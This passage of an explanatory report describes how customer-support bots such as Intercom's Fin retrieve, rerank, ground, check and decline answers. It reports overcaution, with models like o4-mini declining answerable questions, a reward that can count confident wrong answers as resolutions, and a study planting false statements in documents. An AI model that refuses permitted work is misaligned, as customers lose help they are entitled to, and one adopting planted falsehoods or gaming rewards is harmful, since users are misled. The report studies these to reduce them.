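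If two conflicting articles are both correct, the company should not delete either. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which presents a test set of 458 questions with conflicting search results, separates conflicts caused by outdated information from conflicts of opinion and argues that a system should handle them differently. Similarly, two support articles may give different data policies because one is outdated, or because one is for European customers and the other is for Americans. In the second case, the company should keep both and label each with its audience, so that the search returns only the one that applies.

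Duplicate pages do less obvious damage by taking up space in the search results. Elastic's assistant gave GPT-4 only the top three results. When a user asked it to compare versions 8.14.3 and 8.14.2 of the company's Elasticsearch software, none of the three was relevant, and two were about an add-on for Hadoop, a separate data system. GPT-4 relied on its training instead, which predated both versions, and replied that neither had been released. Elastic's engineers found that near-identical versions of the same page often competed for the three places, so they gave all versions of a page a shared identifier and set the search to return only the best match among them.

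Fin can help its customers find both faults. According to Sher, in *Use AI-powered content recommendations to improve Fin*, the software scans a company's content every Sunday and lists up to 20 items, typically about 15 possible contradictions and five duplicates. Staff review the list and decide which article to keep. At that pace, a company with several hundred conflicting articles would need months to clear them, so it makes sense to start with the ones the bot uses most.

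### Keeping companies apart and passages current

A vendor such as Intercom stores the content of many companies. If the search returned a passage from the wrong company, the bot might quote another shop's refund period in an answer that was fluent, grounded and linked to a source. That answer would pass the check against the passages, so the search itself has to exclude other companies' content.

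Early versions of Fin stored each company's embeddings in a separate file and loaded only that file to answer a question. This kept companies' content separate, but loading the file sometimes took 15 seconds for the largest customers. In 2023 Intercom moved to a shared database, which cut response times by about a quarter on average and by more than half for large customers. Each search now covers only one company's account, and further filters restrict it by language and by what the person asking may see. Without that last filter, a shopper could receive instructions meant for shop owners, for example.

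Updates are another source of error, because the bot repeats the old policy until the database holds the new one. Intercom splits and embeds an article whenever someone creates or edits it, and the database makes new material searchable every two seconds. LinkedIn updates its content in batches. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each refresh loads a complete dated copy of the content, labelled by product and language. The search then uses only the latest copy, but older copies stay in storage so the team can go back to one.

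That protection matters because an update can also damage the content. When LinkedIn's embeddings became corrupted, rebuilding them took hours, during which the bot could have answered from bad search results. The team redirected questions to content it knew was safe, which cut recovery time to minutes.

Changing the embedding model means embedding all the content again, because the numbers produced by two models are not comparable. For Intercom, that meant more than 300 million passages (Patel, 2025, *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*), so it did not switch each time a new model topped the public rankings.

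### Finding the articles that are missing

When no article answers a question, the conversation often goes to a support worker, whose reply contains the missing information. Intercom's software compares conversations Fin failed to resolve with the replies support workers then gave, and drafts a new article or an edit to an existing one. It does this when a topic comes up at least once a day for a week, or when questions about it rise quickly over four days. A separate Intercom report groups the unresolved questions of the past 30 days and needs at least ten to produce anything, so a small company may see few suggestions.

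The method leaves out abandoned conversations and those with no human reply, so it misses customers who received a wrong answer and left, the "dark matter" that worried Traynor. A human reply can also be a one-off favour. If a worker refunds one loyal customer after 60 days and the draft turns this into a general rule, the bot will offer the same refund to everyone. Intercom lets staff edit or reject each draft, which helps prevent this.

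Sher's *Mastering knowledge management for great AI support* describes how Intercom maintains the content behind its own support. Intercom releases 10 to 15 product changes a week, which means writing or updating about 90 articles. Staff spend about 30 hours a week on this, another five on errors reported by colleagues and one on the software's suggestions. They also look for articles that Fin uses often but that seldom lead to a resolution. Such an article may be inaccurate or incomplete, or so unclear about its scope that the search returns it for the wrong questions. Intercom reports that Fin automates 97% of the informational questions its content answers directly. That is close to a best case, because the vendor is running its own bot on its own articles and spends roughly one full-time job's hours maintaining them. A shop whose policies rarely change would need much less work.

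### From a conversation to a shortlist

A customer's latest message is often a poor search query. Elastic gives the example of a customer who asks how to configure Elasticsearch on Linux and then writes, "What about Windows?" A search for those three words would return articles about Windows in general. Fin therefore condenses the conversation into one short question, such as "How do I reset my password?" (Yarullin, 2025, *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin*).

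*Rewriting Conversational Utterances with Instructed Large Language Models* (2024) provides independent evidence that this helps, from experiments on two public sets of multi-turn conversations. On the later set, rewriting each question with a language model improved search results considerably over an earlier rewriting method. The best version also had the model answer each question and use that answer when rewriting the next one, which makes sense because customers often refer to something in the last reply. Rewriting adds cost at scale. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarisation task before it moved the task to a much smaller model that it had trained further.

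A bad rewrite of the customer's question is hard to spot later because the steps that follow still work properly. For example, if the condensed question drops the word "faulty", those steps will all use the wrong question.

The software then turns the condensed question into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of every passage the customer is allowed to see. Databases can save time by checking only the passages most likely to be relevant, but they may miss some. Intercom chose to check them all, which took about 100 milliseconds for 300,000 passages in its tests. Customers would hardly notice a faster search, since the language model takes seconds to write a reply.

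Fin keeps the 40 closest passages and passes them to the reranker. The search is fast because the passages' embeddings are computed in advance, but this also means they can't reflect what a particular customer needs. The reranker scores each passage together with the question. This requires a separate calculation for every pair, which is practical for 40 passages but not for 300,000.

Finally, the software takes passages in their new order until they reach a fixed token limit. Intercom's tests used a limit of 1,500 tokens, or about seven 200-token passages. The model never receives the passages below the cutoff.

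### Searching by keyword, by meaning or by both

The older way to search is by keyword. The usual formula, BM25, scores passages higher when they contain the question's words, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for passage length. It works well for exact strings such as error codes and model numbers, where embeddings are weak because two codes that differ by one digit have similar embeddings. Embeddings work better when customers and authors use different words, as with the customer who wrote that an account was locked when the problem was a credit card.

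Many systems use both keyword and embedding search and merge the results. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(k + r) points for each list it appears in, where r is its position in the list and k is a constant that limits the advantage of first place. With k = 60, a passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317. A passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, and ranks lower. The method uses only positions, so keyword scores and embedding scores can be on different scales.

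Combined search does not always rank an exact match first. Elastic's assistant already used both methods when staff asked it about three security flaws by their catalogue numbers. Its top three results included the article for only one of them. The other two results were about different flaws with similar numbers, so the model could explain only one of the three. Elastic's engineers fixed this by giving matches in the titles of security articles ten times the weight. They also wrote a rule that picks version numbers out of a question and favours pages with those versions.

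They tested all their changes together on 12 questions. The average share of relevant results among the top three rose from 39% to 69%. The test included the security and version questions that had prompted the fixes, both of which had scored zero before the changes. Without those two, the share rose from 47% to 67%, but ten questions are too few to show how the assistant would do on ordinary questions.

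LinkedIn also combines the two methods and then reranks the results. As of September 2025, Fin searched by embeddings alone. Intercom had chosen a database that could add keyword search later, but its published experiments compare only embedding models, so they do not show whether keyword search would improve Fin's results. A company whose customers quote part numbers has more reason to add keyword search than one whose customers mostly ask about billing.

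### Training a search model on support questions

General embedding models learn from all kinds of text. Patel's team trained one further on records of about 2 million real support questions. Each record held the 40 passages the search had returned, the scores a language model had given them, and the passages Fin had used in its answer. High-scoring passages that Fin had used became good examples, and low-scoring passages that it had not used became bad ones.

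Training reduced a quantity called the InfoNCE loss:

L = −log [ exp(s · sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(s · sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(s · sim(q, p_j⁻)) ) ]

Here q is the question, p⁺ is a good passage, p_j⁻ is the j-th of four bad ones, and Σ sums over those four. The function sim gives the similarity of two embeddings, and s is a constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to a power, and log is the natural logarithm, its inverse. The fraction is the good passage's share of the total. As that passage's similarity to the question rises above that of the bad ones, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

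For example, let s be 10 and suppose a customer asks about the refund period. The returns article has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and the four bad passages have 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The five exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097, 148, 55 and 20, so the fraction is 2,981/4,301, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If training raises the first similarity to 0.85 and lowers the second to 0.6, the fraction becomes 0.89 and the loss falls to 0.12. Most of the original loss came from the passage at 0.7, which might be about how long refunds take to arrive. Patel's team therefore chose bad passages that the search had returned, because an article on an unrelated subject would already have had a low similarity and changed the model very little.

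The table shows Recall@5, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first five results, for three tests. The first used about 3,000 questions, each with up to three relevant passages and ten irrelevant ones. The second was similar but used data from companies that had not allowed Intercom to train on it. The third used 3,000 English questions with 40 passages each, scored by a language model.

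| Model | Internal test | Companies outside the training | 40 passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Large (Fin's earlier English model) | 78.0% | not reported | 32.9% |
| Snowflake Arctic 2, before further training | 86.8% | 85.0% | not reported |
| Voyage Large 3 (a larger commercial model) | 91.5% | 90.5% | 47.2% |
| Snowflake Arctic 2, after further training | 96.5% | 94.7% | 54.2% |

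The most quoted result is the rise from 86.8% to 96.5%, but Fin had never used the model that scored 86.8%. Fin's English model, BGE Large, scored 80.8% on the English part of the internal test, and the newly trained model scored 96.6%. The improvement over the model customers had been using was therefore larger than the quoted rise.

The internal test was also fairly easy, since picking five passages at random from 13 would find 38% of the relevant ones. With 40 passages per question, even the best model found only 54%. The labels are another reason for caution, because a passage could become a good example only if the old search had found it and Fin had used it. Training on these labels, or testing on others made the same way, therefore reveals little about how well the model finds relevant passages that the old search always missed. The small drop for outside companies is more reassuring,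 because it suggests the model learned something about support questions in general.

### Training a reranker to copy a language model

Intercom first improved on a free reranker by asking a language model to score each passage from 0 to 10 for how well it answered the question. In a live A/B test, the language model raised the resolution rate, but the first version added about five seconds to each reply. The team divided the 40 passages among parallel requests and told the model not to list passages scoring below 5, which helped cut the delay to about 0.9 seconds. Having a stronger model rank all 40 passages at once gave the same resolution rate but took about 40% longer and cost about 15% more.

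Yarullin's team then used the language model as a teacher for a much smaller one. The language model ranked 40 passages for each of 400,000 real questions, and the small model learned to reproduce the order by reducing the RankNet loss:

L = Σ_i Σ_j 1[r_i < r_j] · log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Here i and j each run over all K = 40 passages for a question. The teacher's rank for passage i is r_i, where 1 is the best, and the small model's score is s_i, which is unrelated to the constant s in the search formula. The term 1[r_i < r_j] equals 1 if the teacher ranked i above j and 0 otherwise, so each pair counts once. If the teacher ranked i above j, and the small model scores i at 2 and j at 1, the pair adds log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. With the scores reversed, it adds 1.31. The small model only has to put the passages in the right order, and 40 passages give it 780 pairs to learn from.

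Intercom compared the resulting model with Rerank 3.5, the commercial reranker from the AI company Cohere that Fin was using. In an offline test on 3,000 English questions from more than 1,000 companies, each with 40 passages, the new model raised recall@10 from 63.6% to 72.0%. Language models had set the correct order here too, so the score partly measures how well the student agreed with a grader like its teacher. The team also moved passages to the top of that order if Fin had cited them in a confirmed resolution.

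The next test was closer to real use. The team took 1,500 recent conversations from 685 companies and measured the share of cited passages that fell within the first 1,500 tokens, the text that Fin would read. The share rose from 67.7% to 69.8%, each with a margin of one point. The eight-point advantage in the laboratory shrank to about two points once the token limit applied.

### What the live tests leave open

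In the last test, a live A/B comparison on 1.5 million conversations, the new reranker was as fast as Cohere's, cut the cost of reranking by 80%, and raised the resolution rate by a statistically significant amount. Patel's team ran similar tests of the new search model, one in English and one in other languages, and both showed significant gains. Intercom withheld the sizes of these gains for competitive reasons.

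In a test this large, even a small improvement can be statistically significant. If Intercom split the 1.5 million conversations evenly and Fin resolved about half of them, a rise of roughly 0.2 percentage points would have been enough to meet its threshold. A company with 10,000 conversations a month would gain 20 resolutions a month from a rise of 0.2 points and 500 from a rise of five. Patel wrote that the search improvements meant hundreds of thousands more resolved customers, but didn't give the period or the total number of conversations, so the rise in the resolution rate can't be calculated from that figure.

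The tests also did not measure whether the answers were right. With the new search model, Fin sent an answer more often instead of asking the customer to clarify. Some of those customers will have received a good answer sooner, but others may have received a wrong one and left, which Intercom's method can count as a resolution. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the new models beat the old ones on Intercom's measure, but would need a trial on its own conversations to learn by how much.

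It is hard to tell how much of the reported gains from deployed support bots came from better search. Wang and colleagues reported that LinkedIn's new system raised the share of questions customers settled without staff by 9.0 percentage points in a randomized two-week A/B test. The system also had better instructions, a different way of checking quality and a model that decided when to search, so the test cannot show how much each change contributed. In Copilot, Intercom's assistant for support workers, past conversations had been crowding out official articles. Intercom reported that two changes tested together, searching each type of content separately and reranking with a language model, raised the share of workers Copilot helped by three percentage points and citations of articles by 63%.

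### When a second search does not help

If a customer's wording can cause the search to miss an article, it seems sensible to search again with different wording and merge the results. Medrano and colleagues tested this method, called RAG fusion, under conditions resembling Dell's live system, using 115 questions that a program had generated from known support articles. The standard version searched by keyword and embedding, took ten passages and reranked them. In the fusion version, a language model rewrote the question, the system searched and reranked for each wording, and reciprocal rank fusion merged the two lists. The team tried three instructions for the rewriting.

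The second wording brought in new material, with two of the instructions producing about 15 distinct passages, compared with ten from the standard search. But the rate at which the final ten contained the right article fell from 51.3% to 47.8% with the first instruction, and from 50.4% to 46.1% and 44.4% with the other two. The right article appeared in the top three more often, by 0.9 to 4.4 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Many of the added passages repeated ones already found or gave partly conflicting advice from related articles, and they pushed useful passages out of the final ten. Generating the second question took 0.9 seconds, and the searches took about a fifth longer.

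Reranking the merged list against the rewritten question gave the worst results. The right article came first for only 8% to 16% of questions, compared with about 30% for the standard version. The reranker was matching articles to a question that had drifted from what the person asked.

These differences are small in absolute terms, since a fall from 51.3% to 47.8% is four questions out of 115. The questions also came from the articles and probably shared their vocabulary, so a second wording helped less than it would for a customer who calls a router "the internet box". In the study, the second search helped modestly with the minority of questions where the first had failed. A bot could run the second search only in those cases, for instance when the reranker gives every passage a low score.

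This result is consistent with the evidence for condensing a conversation. Condensing helps with a question like "What about Windows?", which is unusable until software fills in the missing subject. The Dell questions were already complete, and the limit was the number of places in the final list. A team trying a new search technique should therefore count the relevant passages that reach the language model after reranking and cutting, since those steps can erase gains from the first search.

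## Writing an answer that keeps to the retrieved text

After the search and reranking, a language model writes a reply to the customer's question using perhaps seven retrieved passages. The developer guides this step mainly through the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it begins to write.

### What goes into the prompt

Prompts for grounded answers usually put the instructions first, then the passages, then the question. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a paper on splitting documents, includes a prompt in this order. The prompt tells the model to read every document, answer strictly from them and, if they are insufficient, reply only "I don't know based on the provided context."

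A support bot's instructions come from two places. The bot's developer writes the rules for keeping to the passages, and these rules can be the same for every company. The company adds its standing instructions on scope, tone and when to call a human. The left column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete prompt for the refund question, with invented articles.

| Prompt | What the line prevents |
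|---|---|
| Answer questions about orders, delivery and returns at this shop. If a question is about anything else, write OFF TOPIC. | Opinions on politics, or advice about other shops |
| Use only the passages below, even where they differ from what is usual elsewhere. | A refund period that the model absorbed in training |
| Include every condition that applies to a rule. | "Yes, you can", without "if the item is faulty" |
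| Do not treat a list as complete unless its wording makes that clear. | A yes or no about a case the article never mentions |
| Do not apply a rule for one product, remedy or country to another. | A refund promise built from the warranty article |
| If the passages do not answer the question, write NO ANSWER and nothing else. | A guess, or a refusal that software cannot recognise |
| After each statement, give the number of the passage that supports it. | Statements that nobody can trace |
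| Write at most four sentences, in plain and friendly English. | A reply too long or too stiff to be useful |
| Passage 1, Returns: We refund any item within 30 days of delivery. After 30 days, we refund only faulty items. Passage 2, Warranty: We repair or replace faulty headphones free of charge for two years. | An answer from memory |
| Question: Can the customer get a refund for headphones more than 30 days after delivery? | A reply that ignores the earlier conversation |

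Software replaces the codes NO ANSWER and OFF TOPIC with the company's chosen wording and, where suitable, an offer of a handover, so the customer never sees them. Models do not always use the agreed words, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, so a second signal is useful. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) give the prompt they used at the chatbot company Yellow.ai. The prompt requires the model to return its answer with a list of the passages it used, and to leave the list empty if it found nothing relevant. A program can then treat an empty list as a refusal, whatever the wording of the reply.

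Yellow.ai's researchers also publish five sets of standing instructions. One, for an IT helpdesk, limits replies to 100 words and puts sympathy first, then the answer, an optional link and a follow-up question. Another, for an education company's website, restricts the bot to steps the user's role permits, so that a teacher does not receive instructions meant for an administrator.

Instructions from two places can conflict. For a question outside the bot's scope, Yellow.ai's shared prompt specifies one fixed apology and the helpdesk's instructions specify another, so the model cannot follow both. The developer should decide which instruction takes precedence or, as in the table, leave the apology out of the prompt and have the software supply it.

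### Linking an answer to its sources

The list of passages also produces the links that customers see. The model returns only passage numbers, and software looks up the article behind each number and adds its address. The model therefore cannot invent a web address, although it can still pick the wrong passage. With Yellow.ai's prompt, the model gives one list per answer, while with the prompt in the table, it puts a number after each statement. The second method takes up more of the reply, but it shows customers which article supports each claim and makes statements without a number easy to spot.

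A correct link does not prove that the answer came from the linked article. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports a team's entries in a shared test where systems answered scientific questions from search results that included irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 picked out relevant documents with a precision of 0.904, so about nine in ten of its choices were right. But when the team read the outputs, they found that the details in its answers typically did not come from those documents. A support bot that did the same could link to the right returns article but quote another shop's rules.

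### Four ways to depart from the passages

An answer can contradict the retrieved passages, add claims they don't contain, combine two of them incorrectly, or treat missing information as a "no". All four count as hallucinations, but some are easier than others for a reader or a program to spot.

Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example of a contradiction. A customer asked how to reset a password. The articles described a six-digit code sent by email, but the bot's draft described a text message. Contradictions are the easiest departures from the retrieved text to catch, because a sentence in that text rules them out.

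Additions are harder to catch because they often sound sensible. When a customer asked where to get financial advice and whether it would cost anything, Fin drafted an answer saying that advisers usually charge and suggesting that the customer ask friends or search for registered advisers. No article mentioned any of this, and a financial company may not want its bot to offer it. Most of the 148 hallucinations that Intercom collected for this work were plain fabrications. But Intercom found some of them with a program that is best at spotting that kind, so subtler ones are probably underrepresented.

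Merging joins two true statements into a false one, and the error is hard to spot because each half has a genuine source. In the refund example, the returns article allows refunds for faulty items after 30 days, and the warranty article promises to repair or replace faulty headphones for two years. A bot that tells the customer, "You can get a refund on faulty headphones for up to two years", has combined the refund from the first article with the time limit from the second. FaithEval, a public test that *Thomson* (2026) uses to assess a model for legal work, includes a question that invites a similar error. It gives 2009 figures for people who drive alone and 2015 figures for people who share cars, then asks which group was larger in 2009. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

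A bot goes beyond the retrieved text when it reports that something does not exist because no article mentions it. Fin's drafts would state that a company did not support a product when the articles did not cover that product. In another case, a customer asked whether a payroll connection carried a fee, and the draft said there was none, although the articles did not mention fees.

Treating an open list as complete is the same mistake. In Traynor's example, an article gives a few cases that rule out a refund, and the bot takes every other case to qualify, so it makes a promise that the company never made. In the example Reid gave when Intercom launched Fin, the bot reads a list of times when something can happen, concludes that it cannot happen at any other time, and wrongly refuses a request.

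Whoever writes the article can prevent some of these errors by showing whether a list is complete. The shop's returns article allows late refunds "only" for faulty items. Without that word, neither a bot nor a new employee could tell whether the shop might also refund a late parcel. If a list is incomplete, adding "for example" makes that clear just as easily.

### Yellow.ai's test of 13 models

Tripathi and colleagues tested how well models obey such instructions. They took 600 questions from Yellow.ai's internal benchmark and gave 13 models each question with relevant passages and one of the five sets of standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the answers, counting the instructions each one broke and classing it as correct, hallucinated or declined.

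| Model | Instructions broken | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 660 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78% | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 848 | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 83% | 9% | 7% |
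| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 1,094 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,202 | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% | 8% | 16% |

On average, the best model broke 1.1 instructions per answer and the worst broke 2.2. Many breaches, such as leaving out a follow-up question, would do little harm. Others would be noticeable, as when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not follow an instruction to write in HTML, the format that web pages use.

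Following instructions and answering correctly were only loosely related. GPT-4.1 mini broke 1,077 instructions and still got 86% of the answers right. o4-mini broke far fewer, but it declined to answer 16% of the questions, including many it could easily have answered from the passages. A company choosing between them would have to decide whether an unnecessary handover is worse than a badly formatted reply.

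Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. Yellow.ai's researchers chose it as judge because it agreed best with human graders in a trial, but they give no figure for that agreement. If it gave higher scores to answers in its own style, its third place overstates its performance and GPT-5's lead is understated.

The text and the table also give different figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the text, letting the model reason before answering cut its hallucination rate by 1%, but the table shows a fall from 8% to 3%. The table is more likely to be right, since its three shares add up to 100% in both rows. If the hallucination rate fell only to 7%, as the text implies, the second row would add up to 104%.

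### How newer models behave

The models in Yellow.ai's test date from 2025 or earlier. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, would give up a correct answer when a document contradicted it. They chose questions that each model had answered correctly without documents, then changed one statement in the supplied text so that it supported a wrong answer. A strict prompt told models to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a loose prompt let models overrule them.

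On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer 20% of the time under the strict prompt and 8% under the loose one, while Claude Opus 4.6 switched 16% and 6% of the time. Across all 15 systems and three sets of questions, the strict prompt raised the rate of switching by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. When the documents were correct, it barely changed the accuracy of the seven commercial models, so a company that trusts its articles loses little accuracy by using it.

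Zhou and colleagues treat adopting the planted answer as a failure, but a company with unusual policies might worry about the opposite result. About four times in five, GPT-5.6 did not adopt the document's answer, even under the strict prompt. The test probably exaggerates the risk for support bots, because the questions concerned public facts that the model already knew. The researchers also changed only one statement, so other text may still have pointed to the original answer. But the more capable systems adopted the planted answer less often. Under the strict prompt on the trivia questions, the commercial models adopted it 22% of the time on average, compared with 37% for four small open models. A developer can check a bot by putting an unusual refund period into a test copy of an article and asking the bot about it.

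Averaged over the 15 systems, the planted answer succeeded most often near the end of the text and least often in the middle. For the trivia questions under the strict prompt, the rates were 37.0% and 30.3%. Results varied by model. The experiment moved the answer within a text, so it does not show how best to order several passages.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a prompt restricted the model to the retrieved passages, and the answers' faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1 whichever search method was used. The researchers credit the prompt. But their measure penalised only statements that contradicted the passages, so an invented fee that the passages didn't mention would not have lowered the score. A model given no passages scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict.

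*Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested seven small open models with the same passages and the same instruction to answer only from the documents. Their faithfulness scores still differed by as much as 0.215. Some of that gap may come from the models' different default settings, but a prompt that works with one model needs testing again with another.

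### Why Intercom trained its own model

Fin has changed models several times. It launched on GPT-4, and Intercom moved it to Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Traynor told Fortune (2024) that Intercom had compared millions of answers and Claude had resolved the highest share, and that no single failure by the old model had prompted the switch. In March 2026, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), the company's own Fin Apex 1.0 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 in nearly all English-language chat and email conversations.

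Intercom had tried this kind of training before without success. Reid told Chain of Thought that the company had further trained versions of GPT-3.5 and compared them in live A/B tests, but better prompts for standard models helped more. By early 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had nearly caught up with closed ones, and general models had become about as capable as they needed to be to answer from help articles.

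Intercom now cared more about control, especially over when Fin should call a human, than about extra ability. When staff saw Fin make a mistake, they would add a special case to the prompt to prevent it. Eventually, Reid said, a prompt can hold 50 special cases, and a change to one part can alter Fin's behaviour elsewhere. Further training can build those cases into the model's parameters, so the prompt can be shorter.

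Intercom also had financial and competitive reasons to build its own model, Apex. VentureBeat reported that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models. Intercom left its price at $0.99 per resolution, so it kept the savings. McCabe argued that a vendor using the same model as its competitors has no lasting advantage over them. He noted that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had released its own model a week earlier.

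Intercom has not named the open-weight model behind Apex, saying only that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters. According to Doyle in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, Intercom trains its models on past conversations between Fin and customers, along with the articles Fin retrieved. Intercom first removes names and other identifying details. It leaves out conversations with human support workers, and companies can opt out.

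Reid described Intercom's general training method a month before the release of Apex. A model first learns to reproduce example answers through supervised training. In harder cases, it then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score comes from another model's prediction of whether the answer would settle the customer's question. Other parts cover length and the use of bullet points, and other language models judge the answers. VentureBeat reported that Intercom also used reinforcement learning based on resolutions to train Apex.

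A score based on resolutions can count a confident wrong answer as a success, because such an answer can also end a conversation. Intercom therefore needs a separate test for hallucinations. Reid said the company adds every hallucination a customer reports to a set of test cases, runs new models through them, and then compares the models in live A/B tests.

Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%. Fin advertises the two-point lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as 2.8%, which is the relative increase. One large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, but Intercom picked that example, and it compares Apex with the older Sonnet 4.0.

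Intercom also reports that Apex 1.0 produced 65% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the seller's figure, and Intercom doesn't give the underlying rates or explain how it counted hallucinations. In 2024 Intercom put Fin's accuracy at 99.9%. At that level, a 65% cut would reduce wrong answers from 10 in 10,000 to between three and four. At the 4% rate that Yellow.ai's test found for the older Claude Sonnet 4, the same cut would reduce them from 400 in 10,000 to 140. That difference would matter to a bank deciding whether to use the bot.

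Fin now runs on Apex 2.0, which Intercom says produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than the first version. If Intercom counted hallucinations the same way both times, Apex 2.0 produces about 71% fewer than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5, but Intercom's published comparison with it covers a different Apex model, built for multi-step tasks.

### What grounding costs

Keeping to the text can make an answer less useful. After Intercom's checking program rejected the claim that the payroll connection had no fee, Fin's second draft explained which plans included the connection and referred questions about pricing to the support team. The articles supported what it said about plans, but the customer still did not know whether there was a fee. The checker's instructions allow this: "It is ok if the answer doesn't directly address the query". A better reply would have said that the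 help articles do not mention a fee.

There is a similar trade-off in test results. In the comparison of seven small models, one version of Google's Gemma 4 had the second-highest score for faithfulness (0.796) but nearly the lowest for relevance to the question (0.762). In the LongEval test, the team's most faithful system kept to the retrieved text and declined when the text held no answer, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 placed above it in the official ranking while answering mostly from memory. That ranking rewarded good answers to scientific questions, which a model can often learn in training. It would be a poor guide for a shop, whose refund rules may not be in the training data.

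An over-literal bot can also fail to draw conclusions that any support worker would. If a customer's headphones arrived on 3 March and today is 28 March, they are within the 30-day limit, although no article mentions those dates. A customer may write "they've stopped working" where the article has "faulty". Intercom's checker allows for this by grading each problem, so that a very reasonable assumption counts as minor and an unsupported statement as serious. A prompt can also let the model work out dates and match everyday words to the article's terms. The model should still ask a question when the match is doubtful, since headphones that stopped working after a fall may not count as faulty.

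Stiffness is easier to fix, because a company can ask for a warmer tone in its standing instructions. But if every reply must open with sympathy, as in Yellow.ai's helpdesk example, the sympathy sounds odd when someone only wants to know how to connect a printer. Each style rule also gives the model another rule to break, and even GPT-5 broke more than one rule per answer in Yellow.ai's test.

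## Checking answers, declining and handing over

A careful prompt reduces unsupported statements but does not eliminate them. Fin therefore uses a second model call to check each draft before the customer sees it, and passes the conversation to a person if the drafts keep failing. When the retrieved passages do not contain an answer, rewriting the draft cannot help, and the bot should decline. But a bot that declines too often sends staff questions that the articles already answer.

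### A writer and a checker

Fin's research blog described the loop in April 2025. One model call writes a draft from the retrieved passages. A second call, the checker, receives the same passages, the conversation, the customer's question and the draft. Its prompt instructs the model to check the draft line by line for contradictions, invented claims, conflated facts and conclusions that do not follow, with special attention to places where the draft misrepresents a passage to fit the question. The model lists the sentences it flags, with a reason and a grade for each. If any sentence gets a high grade, the whole draft does too.

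If the draft fails, the software returns it to the writing model with the rejected sentences, the reasons and an instruction not to repeat the mistakes. This feedback is about the errors in that particular draft, whereas a standing instruction can only warn against errors in general. The checker then examines the new draft. If no draft has passed after three rounds, a support worker takes over.

In the password example, the checker caught the invented text message, and the next draft correctly described an email. The new draft also added a warning that a missing email might mean the account was closed. The blog does not reproduce the articles, so it is unclear whether they supported the warning. Still, a rewrite can introduce new claims, so the checker has to read the whole draft each time, not only the corrected sentence.

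Intercom tested the loop on 148 known hallucinations. The loop removed 75% of them (about 111). Another 19% (about 28) ended with a handover, mostly because the knowledge base did not cover the question. The remaining 6% (about nine) are the worst outcomes, because the writer reworded the unsupported statement, the checker approved it, and the error reaches the customer.

The 75% is probably too high, since Intercom found some of the 148 cases with the same kind of checker. The set contained no good answers, so the test could not measure how often the checker rejects one. That rate matters because hallucinations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 drafts contain a hallucination and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. It would reject 198 good drafts and at most 100 bad ones. Most of its rejections would be mistaken, and those customers would wait longer for an answer that might be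 vaguer, or for a person they did not need. A company can estimate both kinds of error by having staff grade random samples of the drafts that passed and the drafts that failed.

### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to make a bot decline is to put an instruction in the prompt. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, measured how well this works with 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave it 300 questions with enough information in the passages and 300 without. Depending on the model, the bots still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions without enough information, and refused up to 29.7% of those with enough. SmolLM2, the smallest model, answered nearly everything. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered the fewest unanswerable questions, 40.0%, but refused 18.3%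 of the answerable ones.

More capable models had similar trouble. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including the strongest of the time, and found that their accuracy at refusing fell below 50% on tasks with several documents. Some were too confident and others too cautious. Neither greater size nor longer reasoning improved refusal, but the researchers concluded that training could.

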